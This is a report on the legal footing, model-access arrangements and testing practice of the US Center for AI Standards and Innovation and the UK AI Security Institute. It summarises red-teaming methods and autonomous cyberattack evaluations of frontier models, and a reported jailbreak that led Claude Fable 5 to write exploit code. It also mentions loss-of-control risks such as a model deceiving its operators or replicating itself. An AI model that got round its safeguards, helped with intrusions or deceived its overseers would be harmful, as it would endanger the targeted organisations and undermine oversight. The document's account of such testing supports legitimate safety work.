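# The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute: legal footing, access to models and influence over standards

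## What the two institutes are and what they rest on in law

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute (AISI) are the US and UK government bodies that test the most capable artificial intelligence models. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. AISI is part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the British prime minister. Both institutes date from November 2023 and have since changed names, and neither was created by legislation. By October 2026, CAISI had taken a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This report uses the more familiar acronym, CAISI, throughout.

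The two institutes test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. In the autumn of 2026 these included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The threshold rises as models improve, and each bill or statute that uses the term defines it differently. Because a general-purpose model has no single intended use to check it against, evaluators give it tasks to see what it can do, if possible before the developer releases it (a pre-deployment evaluation).

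### What an evaluation tests

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI's founding paper, set four early priorities for evaluation: capabilities that could help someone mount a cyberattack or acquire a weapon; harms to society, such as manipulation and biased output; the strength of a model's safeguards; and loss of control, for example through a model's ability to deceive its operators or replicate itself. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page now commits the US centre to a narrower set of harms, described as "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", but adds the assessment of adversaries' systems, including a search for backdoors.

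In the simplest method, testers prompt the model for something harmful and record whether it refuses, offers a safer alternative or helps. In red-teaming, they try to get round the safeguards through role-play, misleading instructions or repeated questions. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes both techniques. Models that write code and use tools need a longer kind of test, in which the evaluator gives the model an objective in a simulated environment and leaves it to work.

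AISI published an example, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. It is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, which AISI built with the American security firm SpecterOps to imitate a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network has separate corporate, management and research sections, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection against malicious software. The model starts on an attacker's machine that can reach the network but has no login for it. It must recover the hash (the stored, scrambled form) of the administrator's password for the research systems. AISI gives the model only this objective and has planted no route for it to find.

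Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, recovered the hash in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* gives a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably its fastest run. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

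The models ran without their safeguards, so the result measures only their capability and leaves open whether a member of the public could get the released model to do the same. Several conditions also made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company: no human defenders watched the network, one of the Windows protections against credential theft was off, and a misconfigured router let the models pass off their own connections as internal ones. AISI nonetheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide might have taken the same models further, though a staffed security team might have stopped them.

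Developers run tests of this sort themselves, but the UK government's founding paper gives two main arguments for the state to run them too. The first is that evaluations touching national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. To judge whether a model gives real help with a chemical weapon, for instance, the tester has to know which steps are hard and which details are wrong. Zero Energy benefited from a milder form of this advantage, since the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's technical authority for cyber security, helped review the range's architecture.

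The other argument is that evaluations should be independent of the developers. In 2023 most evaluations of advanced models took place inside the companies that had built them, and neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results. Business Standard reported in November 2026 that much of the testing still happens inside those companies.

Neither argument is conclusive. The argument from secrecy supports a role for the US government more clearly than a role for CAISI, because NIST gives CAISI the lead only on unclassified evaluations and has it coordinate with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. Independence does not strictly require a government, since a private auditor with no stake in the model could provide it. In 2023, however, the UK government counted only a small number of private organisations that did such work on the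 most advanced systems.

The UK government warned that evaluations might miss the full extent of a model's capabilities. It wrote that AISI would not declare any system "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions.

### Origins and changes of name

AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the British government started in April 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). The government soon renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, then turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, around the international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Michelle Donelan, then science secretary, presented the founding paper to Parliament as a command paper, the usual form for a government policy document. Command papers need no vote and make no law. The founding paper gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise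 to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI and stated that the institute was not a regulator.

President Biden's administration announced the American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, in the same month and placed it in NIST. According to EA Crux Project's unsigned wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*, the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, was appointed in February 2024, and its initial budget was $10 million.

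Both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. Peter Kyle, as science secretary, announced the British change, which came first, in *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), a ministerial statement of 24 February, though the OECD puts the renaming in January. He presented the new name as a better description of priorities the team had "always focussed on": chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He added a criminal misuse team to work jointly with the Home Office. He wrote that the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination.

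That last claim is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, in which ministers in 2023 listed biased output and systemic discrimination among the four evaluation priorities. The OECD describes the renaming as broadening the mandate towards security. Judging by the two government texts, it also narrowed the mandate, because bias was moved to other parts of the science department. Loss of control remained a concern, and Kyle accepted that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

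Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed in June, announcing a plan to reform the safety institute into a "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" centre in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. The department was hostile towards the old institute. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* reproduces its complaint about "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and its promise that such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI was to be industry's main federal contact for testing, examine foreign systems and represent the United States in international discussions. NIST now describes part of that international task as guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

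Some people outside the administration saw more continuity than the announcement suggested. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a notice by MacKenzie for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted the group's president, Brad Carson, welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson had a point about the daily work, since the centre stayed in NIST and kept evaluating models for security risks.

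The American centre's third name probably follows from an order of September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that President Trump directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications, on websites and in non-statutory documents. Under the new name, NIST still lists the centre's functions as reaching voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations and helping industry with voluntary standards.

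### The legal basis of CAISI

CAISI has no statute of its own and relies on those that govern NIST, its parent agency. Congress founded NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, in 1901. The act that governs NIST today gives it the general functions of developing methods of measurement and helping industry and other agencies with technical standards. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress added work on AI, including guidelines, technical standards and a voluntary framework for managing risk. These provisions cover the kind of work CAISI does, but they do not create a centre for testing frontier models or give NIST any power over a developer that declines to take part.

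The centre exists because Commerce secretaries have decided that it should. NIST writes that Lutnick "re-established" the institute as CAISI in June 2025. A secretary who can do that by announcement can presumably also close the centre by announcement, or hand its work to another part of NIST. Transformer's July 2026 analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, says that no act of Congress assigns the centre its many duties, which range from managing agreements with developers to evaluating foreign models.

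The third element is money, which Congress appropriates for NIST each year. About $10 million a year goes to CAISI. Congress has some control over the centre because it can raise or cut this sum or attach conditions to it. But an appropriation does not by itself give the centre lasting duties or any authority over companies.

Under this arrangement, control of the centre can shift without a vote. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (12 October 2026), which relays the news site The Information, reports that an unnamed White House official described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited to co-manage the centre about six months earlier.

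### The legal basis of AISI

AISI has even less basis in legislation. British prime ministers create, merge and abolish departments largely on executive authority, using secondary legislation when legal functions or property must be transferred. A unit inside a department, such as AISI, needs no act of Parliament and has no legal personality. It acts under the authority of the department's ministers, who can change its task, name or place.

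Kyle changed AISI's name and emphasis in 2025. In July 2026 Andy Burnham became prime minister and broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute from the start. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, states in part of one sentence that responsibility for AISI moves to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption. On 30 November the footer of AISI's website still named the abolished department.

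The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister. It also showed that a change of government can disrupt a unit of this kind, even when the new government is friendly to it. In Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, now works across the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

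Parliament's regular control over AISI is through funding, as is Congress's over CAISI. The House of Commons votes money to departments through annual estimates, and ministers divide each department's total among its units within the limits of that vote. CAISI's work must also fit the purposes Congress has set out in law for NIST. British ministers have no such text for AISI, and they answer for it to Parliament through questions, statements and committees.

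### Budget, staff and leadership

The two institutes have a similar legal footing but very different resources. In July 2026 Transformer put CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million. Of this, $10 million came from appropriations and the rest was half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal government IT. Transformer reported that AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. An Associated Press report of 30 November, carried by WSOC-TV as *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), puts CAISI's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's.

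Both ratios imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million (some £60 million to £67 million at July's exchange rate), since six times $15 million is $90 million and eight times $10 million is $80 million. The reports differ mainly over whether to count the American loan. These are press figures, and neither report gives a headcount. Taken at face value, Transformer's ratios mean that AISI has up to twice as much money per member of staff. That need not mean higher pay, since computing time and research grants also cost money. If the wiki's figure for the first American budget is right, the yearly appropriation has not grown since 2024, although frontier models have changed greatly in that time.

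CAISI has able staff but less steady leadership. Transformer credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington and names Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as the centre's chosen head. Chris Fall was leading the centre by July. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, an aggregator's rewrite of a news report from the autumn, states that the replacement director resigned after a few months and that the head of NIST was acting director.

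AISI has had a fuller senior team. Hogarth was its chair in July, and de Zoete and Burnikell wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as its directors at the end of November. Jade Leung, who had been both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, gave up those full-time roles at the end of September. She is now AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Transformer had counted her earlier double role among the reasons for AISI's influence across government, so part of that influence rested on one person's appointment, which no statute protected and which has now changed.

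### Four questions behind "statutory or voluntary"

People who call either institute "voluntary" or "non-statutory" may mean any of four things: that no act of the legislature establishes it, that developers may refuse to hand over their models, that nobody can stop a release because of what the testers find, or that the law does not make it the government's lead evaluator. A law could change one of these without changing the others. Congress could write CAISI into law with its present functions, which would change only the first. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill that had reached committee by July 2026, would do roughly that. Parliament could require developers to submit models to a body designated by a minister. If the minister designated AISI, developers would have to give it their models even though no statute established it.

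The answers in early December 2026 were as follows.

| Question | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Does the body exist in statute? | No. NIST does; CAISI rests on the Commerce Secretary's decision. | No. It is a unit of the Cabinet Office under ministerial authority. |
| Must developers submit models? | No. It relies on voluntary agreements. | No. It relies on voluntary agreements. |
| Can anyone block a release on its findings? | CAISI cannot. The Commerce Department can restrict some models through export controls, but no law ties that power to CAISI's tests. | AISI cannot, and no law attaches a power of refusal to its tests. |
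| Is it the lead agency? | In part. It leads unclassified evaluations and is industry's main contact, by executive decision. | In practice, for frontier models, by ministerial choice. |

Both governments describe their institute's agreements with developers as voluntary. NIST lists "voluntary agreements" with developers among CAISI's tasks, and *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express, October 2026) reported that AISI receives models before deployment under voluntary agreements.

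The American answer to the third question is qualified because the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, in 2026. CAISI seems to have tested the model at issue days earlier, but Transformer found little sign that the evaluation affected the outcome. The department held the power to impose the controls and could use it with or without a test.

It is hard to say whether either institute is its government's lead agency on AI. Transformer calls CAISI the primary US government office for overseeing the development of frontier models. In October 2026, however, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI companies. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. The leaders listed in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces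 formation of Super Intelligence Force* come from the intelligence, trade, defence and personnel agencies, and none are from CAISI or NIST. AISI has less competition at home, but it is not the only UK body with a role in AI security. When Kyle renamed it, he also described the NCSC as the national technical authority for cyber security, "including AI".

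## How developers give the institutes access to models

Neither institute can compel a developer to provide a model, so every evaluation before release requires the developer's consent. The process normally starts from a standing agreement. The developer then gives the testers access to the model for a limited time, and the testers run their tasks, discuss their findings with the developer and sometimes publish a result. Both governments announce the agreements but have said much less about the terms on which testers work.

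### The agreements

The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, announced its first research and testing agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, CAISI later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five.

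NIST's press release of that day, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, is the main public account of the American terms. The agreements provide for evaluation before public release, assessment afterwards and joint research. They also support testing in classified environments and allow the work to change as AI advances. NIST attributes the renegotiation of the earlier partnerships to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's directives and to America's AI Action Plan, the administration's AI policy programme.

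The press release is one party's summary and does not quote the agreements. It omits, among other details, how much notice a developer must give before a launch, whether the agreements cover every new model or only major ones, and how either side can withdraw. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether xAI has promised the same as OpenAI, or what CAISI gained or gave up when it renegotiated.

British officials describe AISI's access to models in similarly general terms. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a September 2026 letter in which AISI said it "maintains long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers" and talks to its industry partners daily. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but The Indian Express noted that the announcement did not name all the models under test. Without a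 full list, someone who finds no AISI result for a model cannot know whether AISI tested it and found no concern, is still testing it or never tested it.

### What the developer hands over

An evaluator can use a model the way an ordinary customer does, through an application programming interface (API), which carries requests to the model on the developer's servers. This lets the developer keep the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. NIST does not state whether CAISI usually works through an API or holds its own copy of the weights.

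The refusals and filters in a commercial API can hide what the underlying model is able to do. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. This is a substantial concession, because developers must trust the testers to keep a more dangerous version secure. "Frequently" implies that some evaluations use models with full safeguards, and NIST does not explain who decides which version CAISI tests.

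Evaluators from other agencies may take part in CAISI's evaluations. CAISI also convenes the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of experts from across the federal government. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members in November 2024 came from four departments besides Commerce. The Defense Department's members included its AI office and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence. The Energy Department joined with ten national laboratories, and Homeland Security joined with its cyber defence arm, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The health department took part through the National Institutes of Health.

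By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. They develop evaluation methods, assess national security risks together and run red-teaming exercises on subjects from nuclear and biological security to conventional military capabilities. Developers get one point of contact for expertise that no single agency holds. A company that signs an agreement with a small centre in the Commerce Department may also be giving defence and intelligence staff access to its unreleased model.

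By the time of the May announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. That is about two a month if the count starts with the agreements of August 2024, a respectable rate for a centre with so little money. But NIST does not break the total down by developer or stage of release, or say how many frontier models reached the public without a CAISI test, so the programme's coverage is unknown.

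### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump added a second route for government access with Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) describes the order as a response to new models, particularly Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that far outpaced people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Section 3 of the order deals with access to models, and defines the models it covers by their ability in cyber operations, without considering biological or chemical risks.

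Trump gave three departments 60 days to carry out section 3: the Treasury, the Department of War (the Defense Department's current name) acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through CISA. They had to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers.

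Under that framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". It can also work with officials to choose those partners, who are to get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Anthropic had already released Mythos in this limited way. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* reports that the company expanded access from roughly 50 organisations to 200 on the day of the order, and that Trump set no criteria for selecting partners.

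The 30 days therefore come before the limited release, and the public launch may come later still. The order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer that gave the government a week would still comply with its wording.

An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days for this window, while industry officials had pushed for 14, according to a Politico report cited in Stocktwits' *Trump Signs Executive Order For Early Government Access To Advanced AI Models*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, welcomed the shortened window because laboratories could run the government's review alongside their other preparations without delaying a launch. In a post that Federal News Network quotes, he added that the framework was meant for models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not incremental versions. The order does not include that limit and leaves the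 threshold to the classified process.

The order does not mention CAISI either, though CAISI kept its own agreements. The three departments must consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST, as they build the benchmark and the framework. The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, decides which models are dangerous enough for the new procedure, and NIST is not among the bodies the order names for consultation on that decision.

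Section 3 closes with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models. The disclaimer does not remove powers that come from other laws, and section 5 expressly preserves the authority that departments already hold. The export controls on two Anthropic models, for example, came from outside the order.

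Under Section 5, companies also cannot enforce the order against the government. Officials are supposed to protect a developer's confidential information and intellectual property during the review. If they failed, the developer would have to rely on a separate agreement or another law.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. They would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). White House staff went through it with invited companies on 4 August. Only a select group of possible participants would know the details, according to Forlini (2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The text was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains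 hidden*) and on 13 October, when Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) wrote that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered.

Most of what is public about its contents comes from unnamed people briefed on the August meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites them as saying that a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that neither the capabilities nor the risks are clearly defined. The definition excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This departs from the order, which applies a cyber threshold to AI models in general without distinguishing open from closed ones.

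The same people said that models under review would stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several offices would take part, so no single agency would control the process. The White House also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives results that better reflect what customers will get, but it leaves the developer little time to correct a serious fault before the planned launch.

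The framework may have changed little for developers already working with CAISI. Before the meeting, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that people expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported concern that firms without a briefing might stay out of the reviews because they knew too little about them. Critics quoted in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) warned that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

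There is a reasonable case for classifying the benchmark, since published test questions could leak into training data or attackers could learn from them. It is harder to see why the rules on confidentiality, storage and eligibility need to be classified too. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes only that the order does not require them to be published.

### A worked example: Claude Mythos Preview

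AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview shows more clearly what testers do once they have access. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and AISI published its findings that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The publication gives the design of the tests, the number of attempts and the computing budget. It does not state when or through what channel AISI received the model, whether the safeguards were off, or whether Anthropic read the results before publication.

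The first part consisted of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". AISI sorted the challenges into four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. It allowed Mythos Preview up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per run at the two lower levels and up to 50 million at the two higher ones. Each result is an average over five runs. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025.

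Each of these challenges tests one skill, but in a real intrusion an attacker must chain many steps together across a network. AISI therefore also used a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

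A second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it got stuck in the office-network part of the range and never reached them.

Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so AISI expected a larger token budget to produce more success. An institute with a tight usage limit would have underestimated the model. For evaluations like this one, the amount of computing that an access agreement allows can matter as much as the number of days it allows.

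AISI judged the model at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had directed it to and given it a way in. The test ranges had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. AISI said it would build harder environments. Zero Energy followed in December.

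In May AISI tested a version of the same model from later in its development. This version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be due to chance, since each version had only ten attempts. No model had solved Cooling Tower before, so those successes are better evidence of improvement. Anthropic had not changed the model's name, so a result from April could mislead readers about the version in use by the summer. Access to later versions therefore matters too, and CAISI's agreements at least provide for assessment after release.

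### Who sees the results

Developers are the first people outside an institute to receive its findings. NIST presents CAISI's agreements as a means of sharing information and "driving voluntary product improvements", so a company is free to ignore a weakness that the testers report. Under the June order, agencies share their classified cyber assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may hand over its model and learn only part of what the government found.

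AISI used its Mythos findings to publicly advise organisations to apply security updates regularly, control access, configure systems securely and keep comprehensive logs. It also directed them to a government scheme for basic cyber protection. In this way, the evaluation helped people who could not use the model themselves but might be attacked with it.

CAISI, by contrast, has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (8 November 2026). According to Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to halt public reports on its evaluations of advanced models for national security reasons. Head Topics attributes the halt to gaps in leadership and a change in oversight. Both explanations could be true, but neither source is strong,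 so the cause is less well supported than the halt itself.

Some of CAISI's work still reaches the public through partners. After the centre took its third name, the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed under a partnership with it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* explains that the questions are realistic, have both harmless and dangerous uses, and help measure how much a model adds to what a novice could do alone. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on them. Accuracy was generally around 50%, with the best models at about 67%, and models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the test data private so that developers cannot train on it. The benchmark is useful to evaluators, but it does not replace CAISI's own published findings on a model before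 release.

PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, so results may now be shared within government less formally. Critics cited by Head Topics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings to favour the technology industry. None of these reports identifies an altered finding, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing one if the centre published nothing.

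### Arguments for and against voluntary access

The best-supported advantage of voluntary access is speed. The US institute had agreements with two leading developers nine months after the government announced its creation, and AISI published its Mythos results the same month the model was announced. To require access by law, a legislature would first have had to define which models the law covered. The White House's framework reportedly still lacked a clear definition in August 2026, but a vague definition causes fewer problems when participation is voluntary.

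Supporters can also point to how closely developers cooperate. Developers have given CAISI models with weakened safeguards and agreed to testing in classified settings, and GPT-6 Astra ran without safeguards on AISI's Zero Energy range. A statute could require a company to deliver a specific version of a model, but it would be harder to secure willing help from the engineers who know how to get the best performance out of it. It is uncertain how much of that help would be lost under compulsion, because companies would still have reasons to stay on good terms with their regulator.

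A weaker argument is that a developer will reveal more about a model's faults to testers who cannot punish it. Only the developer knows what it has held back, so the public record cannot confirm this. The developer also has less reason to be candid with such testers if another government department can restrict the model the following week.

CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers allow for changes in technology, and they are also easy to revise when political priorities change. CAISI renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic after a new administration gave it new priorities, and no legislature had to approve the result. A later government could use the same flexibility to narrow the tests.

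Coverage depends on which developers agree to take part. Five had announced agreements with CAISI by May 2026. Meta was not one of them, although it was among the companies that the White House planned to brief on its framework in August. The framework excludes open models, even though their developers cannot recall them after release. Axios also reported that many companies with less advanced systems would probably be left out. That exclusion is easier to defend, because testing capacity is scarce and the most capable models are the most likely to present new dangers.

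A thirty-day window gives testers enough time to run existing tests but not to develop one for an unexpected capability. GPT-6 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range took less than two days, but AISI spent five months preparing the range. The institutes can reduce this problem for risks they foresee by preparing tests between launches. If they discovered an unexpected capability in the third week, they would still have to give an incomplete answer or seek a delay, which only the developer can grant.

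Developers face no legal penalty for refusing either institute access to their models. In September 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported the first release of an Anthropic model that bypassed AISI. A month later the British government announced renewed access, which it had obtained by persuasion. Narayan had lobbied for the change, according to a Telegraph report cited in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

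Other critics doubt that the American system is voluntary at all. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (26 June 2026) argued that Trump's order had really created an involuntary system of preapproval. As evidence, it said that the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable and that OpenAI had apparently limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request. Mondaq took a milder view, that the order stops short of mandatory approval but seems intended to bring about a similar result through voluntary participation.

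These episodes give a developer reason to think that declining a review could hurt it, but they do not prove that the order itself compels anyone, because the government can restrict or pressure a company without it. In Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned of "potential weaponization against companies that have any sort of conflict with the administration" when discussing the government's role in choosing trusted partners. Anthropic was already in such a conflict, having sued to overturn the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply chain risk.

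OpenAI, one of the first two companies to sign with the US institute, called for mandatory testing by CAISI on the day Trump issued the order. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributes this both to real concern about safety and to commercial interest, since compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies. A written rule might also give a firm in OpenAI's position some protection. A licensing law would ordinarily set out the grounds for refusing a release and a way to appeal, while a company that feels pressed into a voluntary review under an unpublished framework has no guarantee of either.

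## What a test result can cause

A finding from CAISI or AISI has no legal force, so it has an effect only when someone else acts on it. The developer may fix the fault or describe it in the system card, the safety report it publishes with a new model. Another government agency may use the finding in its own work. Ministers or White House staff may intervene with a legal order or a request.

Neither institute can require a developer to fix a problem found in testing or mention it in the system card. In the United States, the legal power that mattered most in 2026 was export control, which the Commerce Department exercises through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). White House staff can ask a company to hold a model back, but the executive order of June 2026 did not give them the power to require it. In Britain, the NCSC can advise organisations on how to protect themselves and ministers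 can propose new laws, but neither can stop a release.

### The restriction of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards so that the general public could use it, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total red-teaming Fable's safeguards before the launch, and none of them had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards across a wide range of dangerous tasks.

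Two days after the launch, Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, told senior officials that its researchers had got round some of the model's safeguards. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, which relays several American news reports, says that officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position described a sudden 90-minute deadline, with no prior warning of a security threat. The government had already helped to test the model, but Politico's source said that Amazon had given its opinion at the government's request.

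The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national could access either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Americans could still use the models legally, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's technique had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on less capable models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit code. On this evidence, the technique exposed a gap in the safeguards but didn't give attackers anything they couldn't get from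 less capable models.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and Amazon would not discuss the details. Officials could also reasonably have worried that there were other gaps, since this one was found within two days. Financial Express, citing Semafor, reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the technique. It was unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic disputed the suggestion.

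The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria: how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could obtain it. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first criterion. Without such a scale, officials and the developer can disagree completely about how to respond to a fault, even when evaluators have described it accurately.

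### The legal power behind the letter

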